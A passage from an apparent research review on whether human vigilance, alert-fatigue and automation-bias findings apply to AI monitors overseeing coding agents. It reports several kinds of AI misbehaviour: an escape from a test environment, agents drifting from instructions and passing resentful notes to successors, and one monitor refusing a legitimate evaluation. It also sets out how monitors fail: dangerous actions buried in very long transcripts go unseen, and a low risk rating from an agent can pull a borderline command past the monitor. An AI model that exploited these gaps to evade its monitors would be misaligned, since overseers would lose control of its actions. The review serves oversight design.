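| Repeats for the same patient up by 5 percentage points | 10% lower |
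| Months since a new reminder was introduced | No consistent decline |

These are relative changes. A typical clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If the relationship is causal, a fourth reminder would reduce the rate to 14%, and clinicians would accept slightly fewer reminders in total, 0.56 per visit.

The results do not fit tiredness from a heavy workload, since clinicians with more patients accepted as many reminders as others. But the study compared yearly totals, so it cannot rule out tiredness over a long afternoon. The results do not fit simple desensitisation either, although that test covered only six new reminders. One of the six, for flu vaccination, did show an early peak and a decline, but patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. An earlier randomised study that Ancker and colleagues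 cite did find desensitisation, with responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The most plausible reason repetition matters is that a repeated alert rarely contains anything new. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time. The study did not assess whether each override was a mistake, so the clinicians may have been right. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people match their response to how often an alert turns out to be worth acting on. This is habituation in the broad sense of a learned response to uninformative alerts, which differs from a reaction fading through mere exposure.

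Tired reviewers need rest, but a break doesn't make the prompts more informative. Reviewers who have learned to expect harmless prompts need fewer prompts, each more likely to matter. An organisation can compare these remedies by giving one group of reviewers a break, removing repeated prompts for a second group and changing nothing for a third. It can then test all three groups with the same planted dangerous commands.

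*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, also found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and some staff switched alarms off. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record for another reason, so even a relevant alert can be useless if it appears at the wrong time.

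There is less evidence that removing alerts helps. In one hospital system, pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of ways to prevent harm from medicines, lists other proposals: ranking alerts by severity, asking for a reason when someone overrides a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a prescriber always ignores. So far, single-site studies have shown only that each is feasible. The last proposal is the riskiest for overseeing agents, because a system that learns from a careless reviewer would hide prompts that the reviewer should have read.

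The evidence is good enough to justify removing exact repeats of approval prompts. If an agent asks to run the same harmless test 30 times in a session, a reviewer could approve it once for the whole session, as long as neither the command nor the files it runs have changed. But the evidence is too weak to predict how many additional dangerous commands the reviewer would then catch.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

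People who rely on AI may also become worse at the work itself. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for polyps that could turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the doctors' centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

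A fall of that size would matter to patients. But the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the mix of patients or the season may have changed. The doctors may also have saved their effort for procedures with AI, which would be a change in attention, not a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed.

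| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after they lost the AI than before they had it. Some did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

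The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. The odds that they found a polyp were 0.93 times as high after they had used AI as before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and a temporary effect may have worn off. If so, the danger is greatest for reviewers who use AI every day and occasionally have to work without it, for instance during an outage.

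The brain recordings of essay writers that Mitchell and colleagues cite are much weaker evidence than the colonoscopy studies. They come from a small study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote with a language model, which may only mean that these people were doing less of the work. Connectivity does not measure how well they write or review.

The colonoscopy studies measured performance in real work, and together they make loss of skill a reasonable concern but don't establish it. They involve 32 doctors and a visual task with immediate, hands-on practice. Reviewing an agent's code depends more on knowledge and reasoning, which may fade more slowly or more quickly. An organisation can test whether its reviewers are losing skill by having them check some work without AI before they start using it and again every few months, with faults of similar difficulty each time.

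## Deciding whether a construct applies to a machine

An AI monitor can follow bad advice, or miss dangerous commands more often late in a session than early on. Designers may call these errors "automation bias" or "fatigue", the names psychologists use for similar errors in people. The choice of name matters because a designer who thinks a monitor is tired will expect a rest to help. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of people, and their solution, construct validity, can also be used for machines.

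### How a construct earns its name

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of how to decide what a test measures. One of its examples is a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Suppose students' scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they learn that they have failed a psychology exam, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Anxiety would explain this, but so would ambition, since ambitious students have more to lose. The scores also correlate with how tense other students think the person is (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking (0.55). They have almost no relationship to social class or career aims, which should be related to ambition. These results favour anxiety as the explanation.

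Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that link a construct to observations and to other constructs. A construct gets its meaning from this network, not from any one test. Physicists can speak of the temperature of both the sun and the gas in a room, which they have to measure in different ways, because one theory covers both. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", but a construct could also apply to a machine if the machine followed the same laws. A similar score on one test does not show that it follows them.

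Psychologists often don't check whether a measure captures the intended construct, even in people. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Replication can't solve this problem, because many laboratories can get the same result and all be wrong about what they measured.

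### Two meanings of "vigilance"

Psychologists call it the "jingle fallacy" to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. This mistake is easy to make with "vigilance." The research that began with Mackworth's clock uses the word to mean sustained attention to rare events, while *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the ability to judge which information from others to use and which to discard.

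Robinson and colleagues gave six language models 24 tasks: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, choosing the best deal among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answers and gave the agents either helpful or malicious advice. Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. The other success rates, calculated from the average changes the paper reports, were roughly as follows.

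| | No remedy | Warning in the prompt | "Vigilance harness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious advice | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Helpful advice | 91% | 76% | 74% |

These results say nothing about whether an AI monitor misses more after an hour of watching. Two of the three kinds of task consisted of a single decision, and the comparison was between kinds of advice, not between early and late decisions. Equally, the vigilance decrement in people cannot predict how often an agent will follow a bad tip. The remedies differ too. Mackworth found that urging observers to be attentive had no effect, whereas warning the agents that advice might be manipulative recovered nearly half of what they had lost. (On the coding tasks, though, the warning made almost no difference.)

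The agents' problem was not that they couldn't recognise bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The harness puts these ratings to use. One query extracts the advised action, another rates it without seeing the adviser's wording, and a third chooses an action independently. In a task with a single decision, a positive rating v gives the adviser a weight of

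λ = 0.5 + v² ÷ 4

If the advice differs from the agent's own choice, the agent follows it only when λ is higher than the agent's estimated success rate. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, v must be above about 0.89. At the average rating for helpful advice, λ is only 0.57, so the agent keeps its own choice. With these settings, the harness mostly makes agents ignore their advisers. This helps explain why the benefit of helpful advice fell from about 20 percentage points to about 3, although the paper's abstract describes that benefit as retained.

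### Four reasons a human finding might hold for a machine

Some results follow from the task itself and apply to any observer, person or program, that meets the assumptions. For example, when danger is rare, an observer minimises total errors by using a stricter criterion for reporting it. A designer can calculate the direction of such an effect, and often its size, without knowing how the machine works. A monitor that does not minimise its total errors may behave differently.

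If instead the same mechanism produces an effect in people and in a machine, nearly everything known about the effect in people should apply to the machine. A designer can expect the effect to respond in the same way when its cause gets stronger, the same remedies to work, and even related effects that nobody has yet looked for in machines. The claim that the mechanism is the same needs the most evidence. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) arranges claims about language models on a scale, from using a model as a research tool, through describing its behaviour and simulating people, to explaining human cognition. Each claim needs all the evidence required for the weaker ones, plus more. For the strongest, researchers must show that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones, not just that the model and people give similar answers.

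Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they can acquire a human pattern of behavior without its human cause. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which models, like people, reasoned more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about abstract or implausible ones. A designer can expect a learned pattern to appear when the input resembles text in which people show it, and to change with the wording, the model and its training. The amount of exposure that produces an effect in people, and the remedies that reduce it, may not work the same way in a model. For example, a model might write more carelessly when its prompt describes a long shift, but not after working just as long without such a prompt.

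Finally, the resemblance may be accidental. Lin cites a test of recognising social blunders on which LLaMA2-70B, a model that did poorly on most related tests, outscored both people and GPT-4. When the researchers added stories in which the speaker evidently knew the relevant facts, the model did not adjust its answers. It had been answering every time that the speaker did not know, which happened to be correct in the original stories. In such a case, research on humans gives no basis for predicting what the model will do, so the designer has to find the actual cause of its behaviour and predict from that.

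### The case for giving models psychological tests

Researchers who apply psychological tests to models can point to stable scores and successful predictions. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-item questionnaire to 248 people and ran it 500 times on each of four models that are now old. The items covered how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. In every model except LLaMA-2, answers to items on the same topic correlated closely enough to meet the usual standards. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use also predicted the intention to keep buying in people and all four models.

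| | People | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of usefulness | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Weight of ease of use | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Variation in intention explained | 60% | 44% | 37% | 20% | 18% |

In Li and colleagues' study, people's intentions depended mainly on ease of use, while every model's answers depended mainly on usefulness. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the networks differ. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models match people, because every weight is positive and statistically significant. A shop that surveyed GPT-4o instead of its customers would work on usefulness when ease of use matters more to them.

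The stable scores also have a simpler explanation. To get varied answers, the researchers assigned a random answer to one question, then had the model answer the rest with all its earlier answers in view. A model that simply keeps its later answers similar to its earlier ones will look consistent. GPT-4o's answers about usefulness were more consistent than people's (0.96 compared with 0.83, where 1 is the maximum), and Cronbach and Meehl warned that high consistency can lower validity. The models also don't buy anything, so their stated intentions can't predict purchases. The study is reasonable evidence that models have learned roughly how people's answers go together, which is part of what Li and colleagues set out to test, but poor evidence that models have the attitudes themselves.

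Hagendorff and colleagues make a stronger case, because they distrust questionnaires and recommend experiments. In a good experiment, the model should behave one way if it has a certain ability and another way if it does not, and controls exclude other explanations. This approach works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and it measures the behaviour that users encounter. They caution that methods that need a body, such as measuring pupils, do not transfer to a language model, and that a failed test does not prove that an ability is missing, since people also make mistakes in sums they can do. They report that many human-like biases in earlier models had largely disappeared in later ones, perhaps because the later models reasoned better or because their training text included the tests. Either way, a human finding that held for one monitor needs to be tested again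 when a newer model replaces it.

### Scores that change their meaning

Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical pattern in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. In one study of moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Stable answers alone would not show that a construct applies, because a measurement can be consistently wrong, like the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water.

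Lin's remedy is to check both whether a score means what its name implies and whether an experiment shows what caused the score to change. Psychologists usually keep these two kinds of check separate, but studies of models need both because the same output often serves as the measurement and as the result. Lin also proposes "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory but drop the human mechanism. Tests built for models can work better than borrowed ones. Lin cites a sentiment measure, adapted for models, whose scores correlated above 0.85 with the tone of the text the models wrote.

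*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a related criticism of research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers do not share. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers thought she had invented a phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

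Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in scheming research, including reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theory, and words such as "pretending" that imply mental states. One paper claimed that models know when someone is testing them, on the evidence that they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor photographs without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. They also suggest a control for experiments that give a model conflicting instructions about shutting down. Researchers could give the model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown experiment has measured a response to conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive.

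The objection that the evidence comes from invented scenarios has since weakened. Robinson and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can cause this kind of harm, but it does not establish which construct explains it.

Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that the stakes are too high to wait for good evidence. They answer that letting the stakes influence how one reads the evidence encourages groupthink. They are right about how to read evidence, but a designer can still take precautions when the evidence is weak. For example, a designer can restrict an agent's permissions after one alarming incident without deciding whether the agent was scheming.

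The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because Hagendorff and colleagues, Lin, and Summerfield and colleagues all call for experiments with proper controls. Designers can therefore legitimately draw hypotheses about a machine from findings about humans, as long as they test those hypotheses.

### A sequence of tests

Suppose a designer suspects that an AI monitor shows automation bias towards a simpler filter that judges each command first. The following six tests, done in order, would show how much of the human research applies.

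1. Define the construct without reference to a body. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends keeping a construct's role in its theory and removing whatever presupposes human experience. Conscientiousness in a model cannot mean self-discipline, but it might mean consistently well-organised answers. Lin also recommends a plain label for the behaviour until there is evidence for the human one. Here the label could be "adopting the filter's wrong verdicts", which requires no feeling of trust.
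2. Vary the dose. Give the monitor histories in which the filter was right 60%, 80% or 99% of the time, followed by a wrong verdict on a command. If the human finding applies, the monitor should defer more to the more reliable filter. Some of that increase is sensible for any observer, so the command must be plainly dangerous in itself.
3. Rule out simpler causes. A history makes the input longer, so compare it with an equally long history that contains no verdicts. Check too that the prompt does not tell the monitor to rely on the filter. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in which the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers.
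4. Check other wordings and other models. Lin describes a test of reasoning about false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Running one prompt 1,000 times is no substitute, because the answers all come from the same model and do not amount to 1,000 independent participants.
5. Try the remedy that works in people. Cognitive forcing, such as deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced over-reliance in people. The monitor could record its own verdict, then see the filter's and have a chance to revise. Hiding the filter's verdict completely would remove its influence on any system, so success there would reveal nothing about the cause.
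6. Predict an outcome that matters for oversight. Count the planted dangerous commands that the monitor approves and the safe ones that it blocks. Asking the monitor how far it trusts the filter will not do, because models' descriptions of themselves can diverge from their behaviour, as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports.

A failure means something different at each stage. If every definition of the construct requires a body, the designer should stop there. If input length explains the effect, the monitor needs shorter inputs, whatever the human research recommends. An effect that appears in only one model may still matter to an organisation that uses that model, but the claim should name the model and the prompt. If the human remedy fails and the monitor still misses dangerous commands more often after wrong verdicts, the designer has a real problem to fix and no reason to expect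 other human remedies to work.

### Anchoring in language models

Anchoring easily passes the first test, because a system doesn't need a body for its judgement to shift towards a number it saw earlier. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small models 100 factual questions with nine possible answers each. Before each question came an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or a high number. All four models shifted towards the number, by 2% to 20% of the range of possible answers. The extra text could not explain the shift, because the control version kept the sentence and replaced only the number, with a string of Xs of the same length.

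Anchoring in AI agents is much less stable across wordings and models. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions that varied the model family, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Results ranged from strong anchoring to no effect to strong shifts away from the anchor. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a check on robustness. Vaccaro therefore proposes that researchers commit to their models, prompts and analyses in advance, and report how many prompts they tried beforehand. The range does not show which results are typical. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly shifts toward the anchor in six small models, with occasional reversals in one.

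Anchoring replicates well in people, but that does not help predict which of these results a given monitor will produce. There is also little sign that people and models share a mechanism. Owusu and colleagues traced the effect to particular pathways inside each model. These were mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but earlier in the Llama models, and further training to follow instructions changed which pathways mattered most. Because the pathways differ even between two families of language models, similar answers from a model and a person are weak evidence that the two work alike.

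Learning from human text is a more plausible explanation, because two of the four models showed the effect even though they had been trained only to predict text. The models might have learned to imitate people's anchored judgements, or they might have learned that a number in a passage is usually relevant to what follows, in which case the resemblance to human anchoring would be a coincidence. Experiments have not yet distinguished between these possibilities, and neither justifies assuming that the effect is the same size in models as in people.

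Anchoring becomes a practical danger for oversight when an agent reports its own estimate of risk. Suppose a monitor blocks commands that it rates above 50 out of 100, and would rate a certain command at 56. If a low rating from the agent pulls the monitor's rating down by 10 points, the command goes through. A command that the monitor would rate at 90 is still blocked, so only borderline cases are affected. The agent's rating may also contain real information, so a fair test of anchoring would use a random number instead. Whatever such a test finds, it is easy to withhold the agent's rating until the monitor has given its own. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code already works without seeing the agent's commentary.

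### Sleep loss and glucose

Some constructs, such as sleep loss, fail the first test. Sleep loss deprives a body of something it needs, and its dose is measured in hours awake. A model has no body and no hours awake, so a designer has nothing to vary. In normal use, its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) also stay the same however long it runs.

One version of the strength model held that self-control uses up glucose in the blood. Without the reference to blood, the claim is that a supply falls with use and recovers with rest or sugar. A language model has limits too, such as the amount of text it can take in at once. But that limit depends on the length of the text, not the effort of the work, and deleting text restores the space immediately. A designer who finds that a monitor does worse with long inputs should describe the problem that way, because calling it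 "depletion" would add predictions about rest and effort that have no basis.

If a researcher told a model that it had been awake for 30 hours and had not eaten, and its answers got worse, the most likely reason would be that it had learned how people describe exhaustion. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who can play a gangster without becoming one. Such a result would justify keeping these descriptions out of a monitor's prompt, but not scheduling breaks for the monitor. Research on sleep loss is still relevant to human reviewers who work night shifts.

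## Testing fatigue and vigilance in language models

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) tries to define fatigue without reference to a body, which nobody can do for sleep loss. The paper uses "cognitive fatigue" to mean a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a language model writes a single text. Its method computes three signals as the model generates each token (a word or part of a word).

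- Attention to the prompt (A): to choose the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A is the total weight on the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
- Drift (D): the distance between the model's internal state now and its state at the end of the prompt.
- Entropy (E): the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is zero when it is sure of one token and rises as more become likely. The team treats values from 3.8 to 5.0 as healthy.

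The Fatigue Index combines them:

FI = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.25 × drift penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty

Both penalties run from 0 to 1. The drift penalty is D divided by a fixed cap, and the entropy penalty grows as E moves further outside its healthy range. Suppose a model gives the prompt 20% of its attention, has drifted half as far as the cap, and has an entropy of 1.9, half the lower limit of the healthy range. The index is then 0.32 + 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.62, above the alert threshold of 0.50.

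### What the index measures

According to the paper's abstract, the index predicts "task degradation" with an AUROC of 0.95 and repetition with a correlation of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detailed results instead list an AUROC of 0.976 and correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. Both results concern repetition, because the "degraded" answers were the quarter with the most repetition. Marwah and colleagues did not test whether the index predicts wrong answers.

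The study compared nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but ran its main tests on another small model, OPT-2.7B. No answer was longer than 120 tokens, or about 90 words, while an agent's log can be thousands of times longer.

The index is also partly circular, because it uses signs of repetition to measure repetition. A model that repeats itself assigns a high probability to its next token, which lowers entropy, and entropy alone achieved an AUROC of 0.954. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Attention has the largest weight in the index but did worse than chance on its own (0.31), so the most repetitive answers seem to have kept more attention on the prompt. The healthy range for entropy is also doubtful, since all nine models averaged below 3.8. Llama-2-13B-Chat had the lowest average and kept producing grammatical stock refusals,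 which Marwah and colleagues call "safety fatigue". A model whose entropy was low because it had learned the answer would receive the same penalty.

Designers can test fatigue as they would any other construct borrowed from psychology. It passes the first test because it can be defined without reference to a body. The dose is the length of the text and the position of the evidence in it. With 1,446 tokens of input, attention to the prompt was near zero from the start of the answer, whereas with 192 tokens it stayed much higher. Much of this difference follows from the length of the input. If a model spread its attention evenly, 64 tokens would get a third of it in the shorter input and about 4% in the longer one, so with the longer input the model would look "fatigued" before it generated any text.

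Evidence at the front of the prompt received five to ten times as much attention as evidence in the middle or at the end. The gap stayed the same throughout the answer, unlike human fatigue, which builds over time. Marwah and colleagues also reduced the model's numerical precision from 16 bits to 4. Entropy then fell further and more erratically, but attention and drift hardly changed.

None of these causes involves effort. A standard model does the same amount of computation per token for a hard question as for an easy one of equal length, so nothing in it corresponds to trying harder.

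### A pause and a restart

Rest cannot help a language model, because the model computes each token from its parameters and the text so far, and an hour's pause between tokens changes neither.

Restarting a model with less text does change its input. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol six sets of long tasks. In one version, the record of the task kept growing. In another, the model regularly wrote a summary and started afresh with only the task and the summary. The most extreme version restarted the model after every action. Across 22 comparisons for each model, the restarts changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most five comparisons per model.

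| | Full history | Restart after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, repairing code | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, command-line tasks | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, repairing code | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line tasks | 87.6% | 84.3% |

These results show that restarts do little harm. They are weaker evidence that restarts restore lost performance, because the typical run with a full history reached only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, and performance may have declined little by then. Belcak and colleagues found larger gains on tests with long documents. Accuracy rose by up to 40 points when the models looked up passages instead of reading everything at once, but this also changed what the models read.

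Unlike a person who has rested, a restarted model has only a summary of its earlier work. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that must recall one result from a long series of coin tosses and will fail if the summary omitted it. Their solution is a searchable record of everything that happened.

Marwah and colleagues call the name "cognitive fatigue" an "intentional analogy" and warn against taking it literally. The name helps by drawing attention to decline within a single run, which a test of short answers would miss. But it also suggests that hard work worsens the problem, that a break relieves it, and that a model carries its tiredness into the next task. "Repetition detector" would be a better name for the index, and "long-input degradation" a better name for the wider problem.

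### Long inputs in larger models

It is well established that larger models perform worse as their input grows. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) reports that this happens, though unevenly, even on simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words. Distraction by irrelevant text cannot be the whole cause. A web summary of this research, also titled *Context Rot*, describes experiments by Du and colleagues in which performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% although the models could retrieve everything they needed, and the decline persisted when blank space replaced the irrelevant text.

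*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. Every model did worse with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also made up answers more often. When asked about things the documents did not mention, Llama 3.3 70B made up answers 54% of the time with the longer input, up from 42% with the shorter one.

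How much long input hurts a model's performance depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall of facts stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but models got steadily worse at tracking something through a long chain of changes, where one missed step spoils the result. A monitor should therefore be better at finding a particular command in a long log than at working out which permissions apply after dozens of changes. More reasoning helps somewhat. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from new material in their input. All models did worse with longer material at every level of reasoning effort, but extra effort helped more of them when the material was long. The longer material was also harder for reasons other than length, so this test does not isolate the effect of length.

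*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that in long web searches, models with very long inputs tended to stop early with uncertain answers. Managing the contents of the input reduced the problem, though an observer might have described the models as weary.

### Drift from instructions

Agents on long tasks can also drift from their instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the instructions receive a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows, the same dilution that raises the Fatigue Index.

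*ContextEcho* (2026) found that drift in long coding sessions was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, whereas fatigue should build up over a session. Newer models tested in September 2026 differed widely. Claude Opus 5 drifted most, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. The absolute amount of drift depended on which model judged it, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

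*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that performance began to fall with the first turn of a dialogue, and that a verified record of the current state removed this decline. Such an early decline makes any alarm that compares a model with its own earlier behaviour less reliable, because the baseline already includes the fault.

Some drift that might look like a loss of concentration has an even simpler cause, an unclear instruction. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that managed a simulated budget. One of them, GPT-5-Mini, struggled to keep to its goal until the researchers stated explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. It then did so consistently.

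### Agents that complain about their work

Models can also write as if they were weary or resentful. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised a technical document as "Worker C" in a team of four. A manager quickly accepted the work in half the sessions, and in the rest rejected adequate work over five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The models then answered a survey about politics and work.

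After the grinding sessions, the models expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The shift was only 2% to 5% of the scale, but for Sonnet this amounted to a Cohen's d of 0.6. That figure is hard to compare with effects in people, because repeated runs of one model usually vary less than different people do. Pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement made no large difference.

In a smaller follow-up, agents left notes for later instances of themselves. In one note, Gemini advised its successor to remember "the feeling of having no voice". New agents that read notes from grinding sessions expressed similar attitudes, although their own work was light. The attitudes carried over through the notes, so an agent that started without one would not have inherited them, even though the effect resembles tiredness that lasts into the next day.

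The experiment does not show that repetition caused the complaints, because the grinding sessions also contained unexplained rejections and more text. Models are trained on many accounts by people who resented arbitrary managers, and Hall and colleagues accept that the agents may have been playing the role of such a person. A fairer test of repetition would have the manager accept five similar summaries in a row and compare the result with that of an equally long session of varied work.

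Hall and colleagues measured what the models wrote about their work and left the effect on the quality of that work to later research. A model could easily complain while summarising as well as ever, or get worse without complaining. An organisation worried about overworked agents should therefore check their output for errors before and after the repetitive work, rather than rely on expressions of weariness. The follow-up does give a reason to read the notes that agents pass to one another.

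### Monitors and long transcripts

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, so AI monitors have some of the longest inputs. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested whether Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 could spot subtly dangerous actions by a coding agent. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when they came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they appeared on their own. The models had the most trouble finding obvious dangers in the middle of a transcript.

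This resembles a vigilance decrement, but the monitor read each transcript all at once and gave one verdict, so its performance had no chance to decline over time. A fresh copy of the monitor would do just as badly with the same transcript. The closest human equivalent is a proofreader given a longer document. A half-hour break helped Mackworth's observers but would do nothing for a model. Periodic reminders in the transcript did partly help these monitors.

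Long transcripts can also make monitors too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), seven Claude models rated how suspicious an agent's bank transfers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each harmful transcript had a matching harmless version. When transcripts exceeded 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful and harmless transcripts nearly the same average score. When one model first extracted the relevant facts and another judged only those facts, the gap grew to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. Longer transcripts usually also contained a different mix of activities, so length may not explain all of the decline in the monitors' ability to tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

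One failure in this study was unrelated to transcript length, and research on human attention would not have predicted it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate any short transcript in which an agent split a forbidden payment into smaller ones, apparently because it misclassified the evaluation as a request to help with money laundering.

Some monitors do not get worse as transcripts get longer. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) gave seven models two runs and a rule for comparing them, and asked whether a service had leaked one customer's data to another. As the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, two models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The average fell smoothly, but no individual model did. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code is another exception, since its blocking rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. Results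 on short transcripts did not reveal which of Xu's monitors would fail on longer ones, so each monitor needs its own test.

The most carefully controlled experiment shows how easily the effect of something else can be mistaken for an effect of length. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) had monitors review an agent's planned actions in batches of one to eight. Each batch with a wrong final action had an otherwise identical version with the right one, and a monitor judged the two separately. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B on shop orders and refunds, with d′ and c calculated from the reported rates.

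| Actions per batch | Wrong plans caught | Correct plans rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.4 | −1.7 |

In the biggest batches, the monitor rejected nearly every action and could barely tell right actions from wrong ones. Rejecting so much also raised its number of catches, so counting only catches would make bigger batches look better. Its criterion for rejecting an action became looser, whereas people's criterion for reporting a problem usually becomes stricter over a long watch. All six monitors, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did best with one or two actions per batch.

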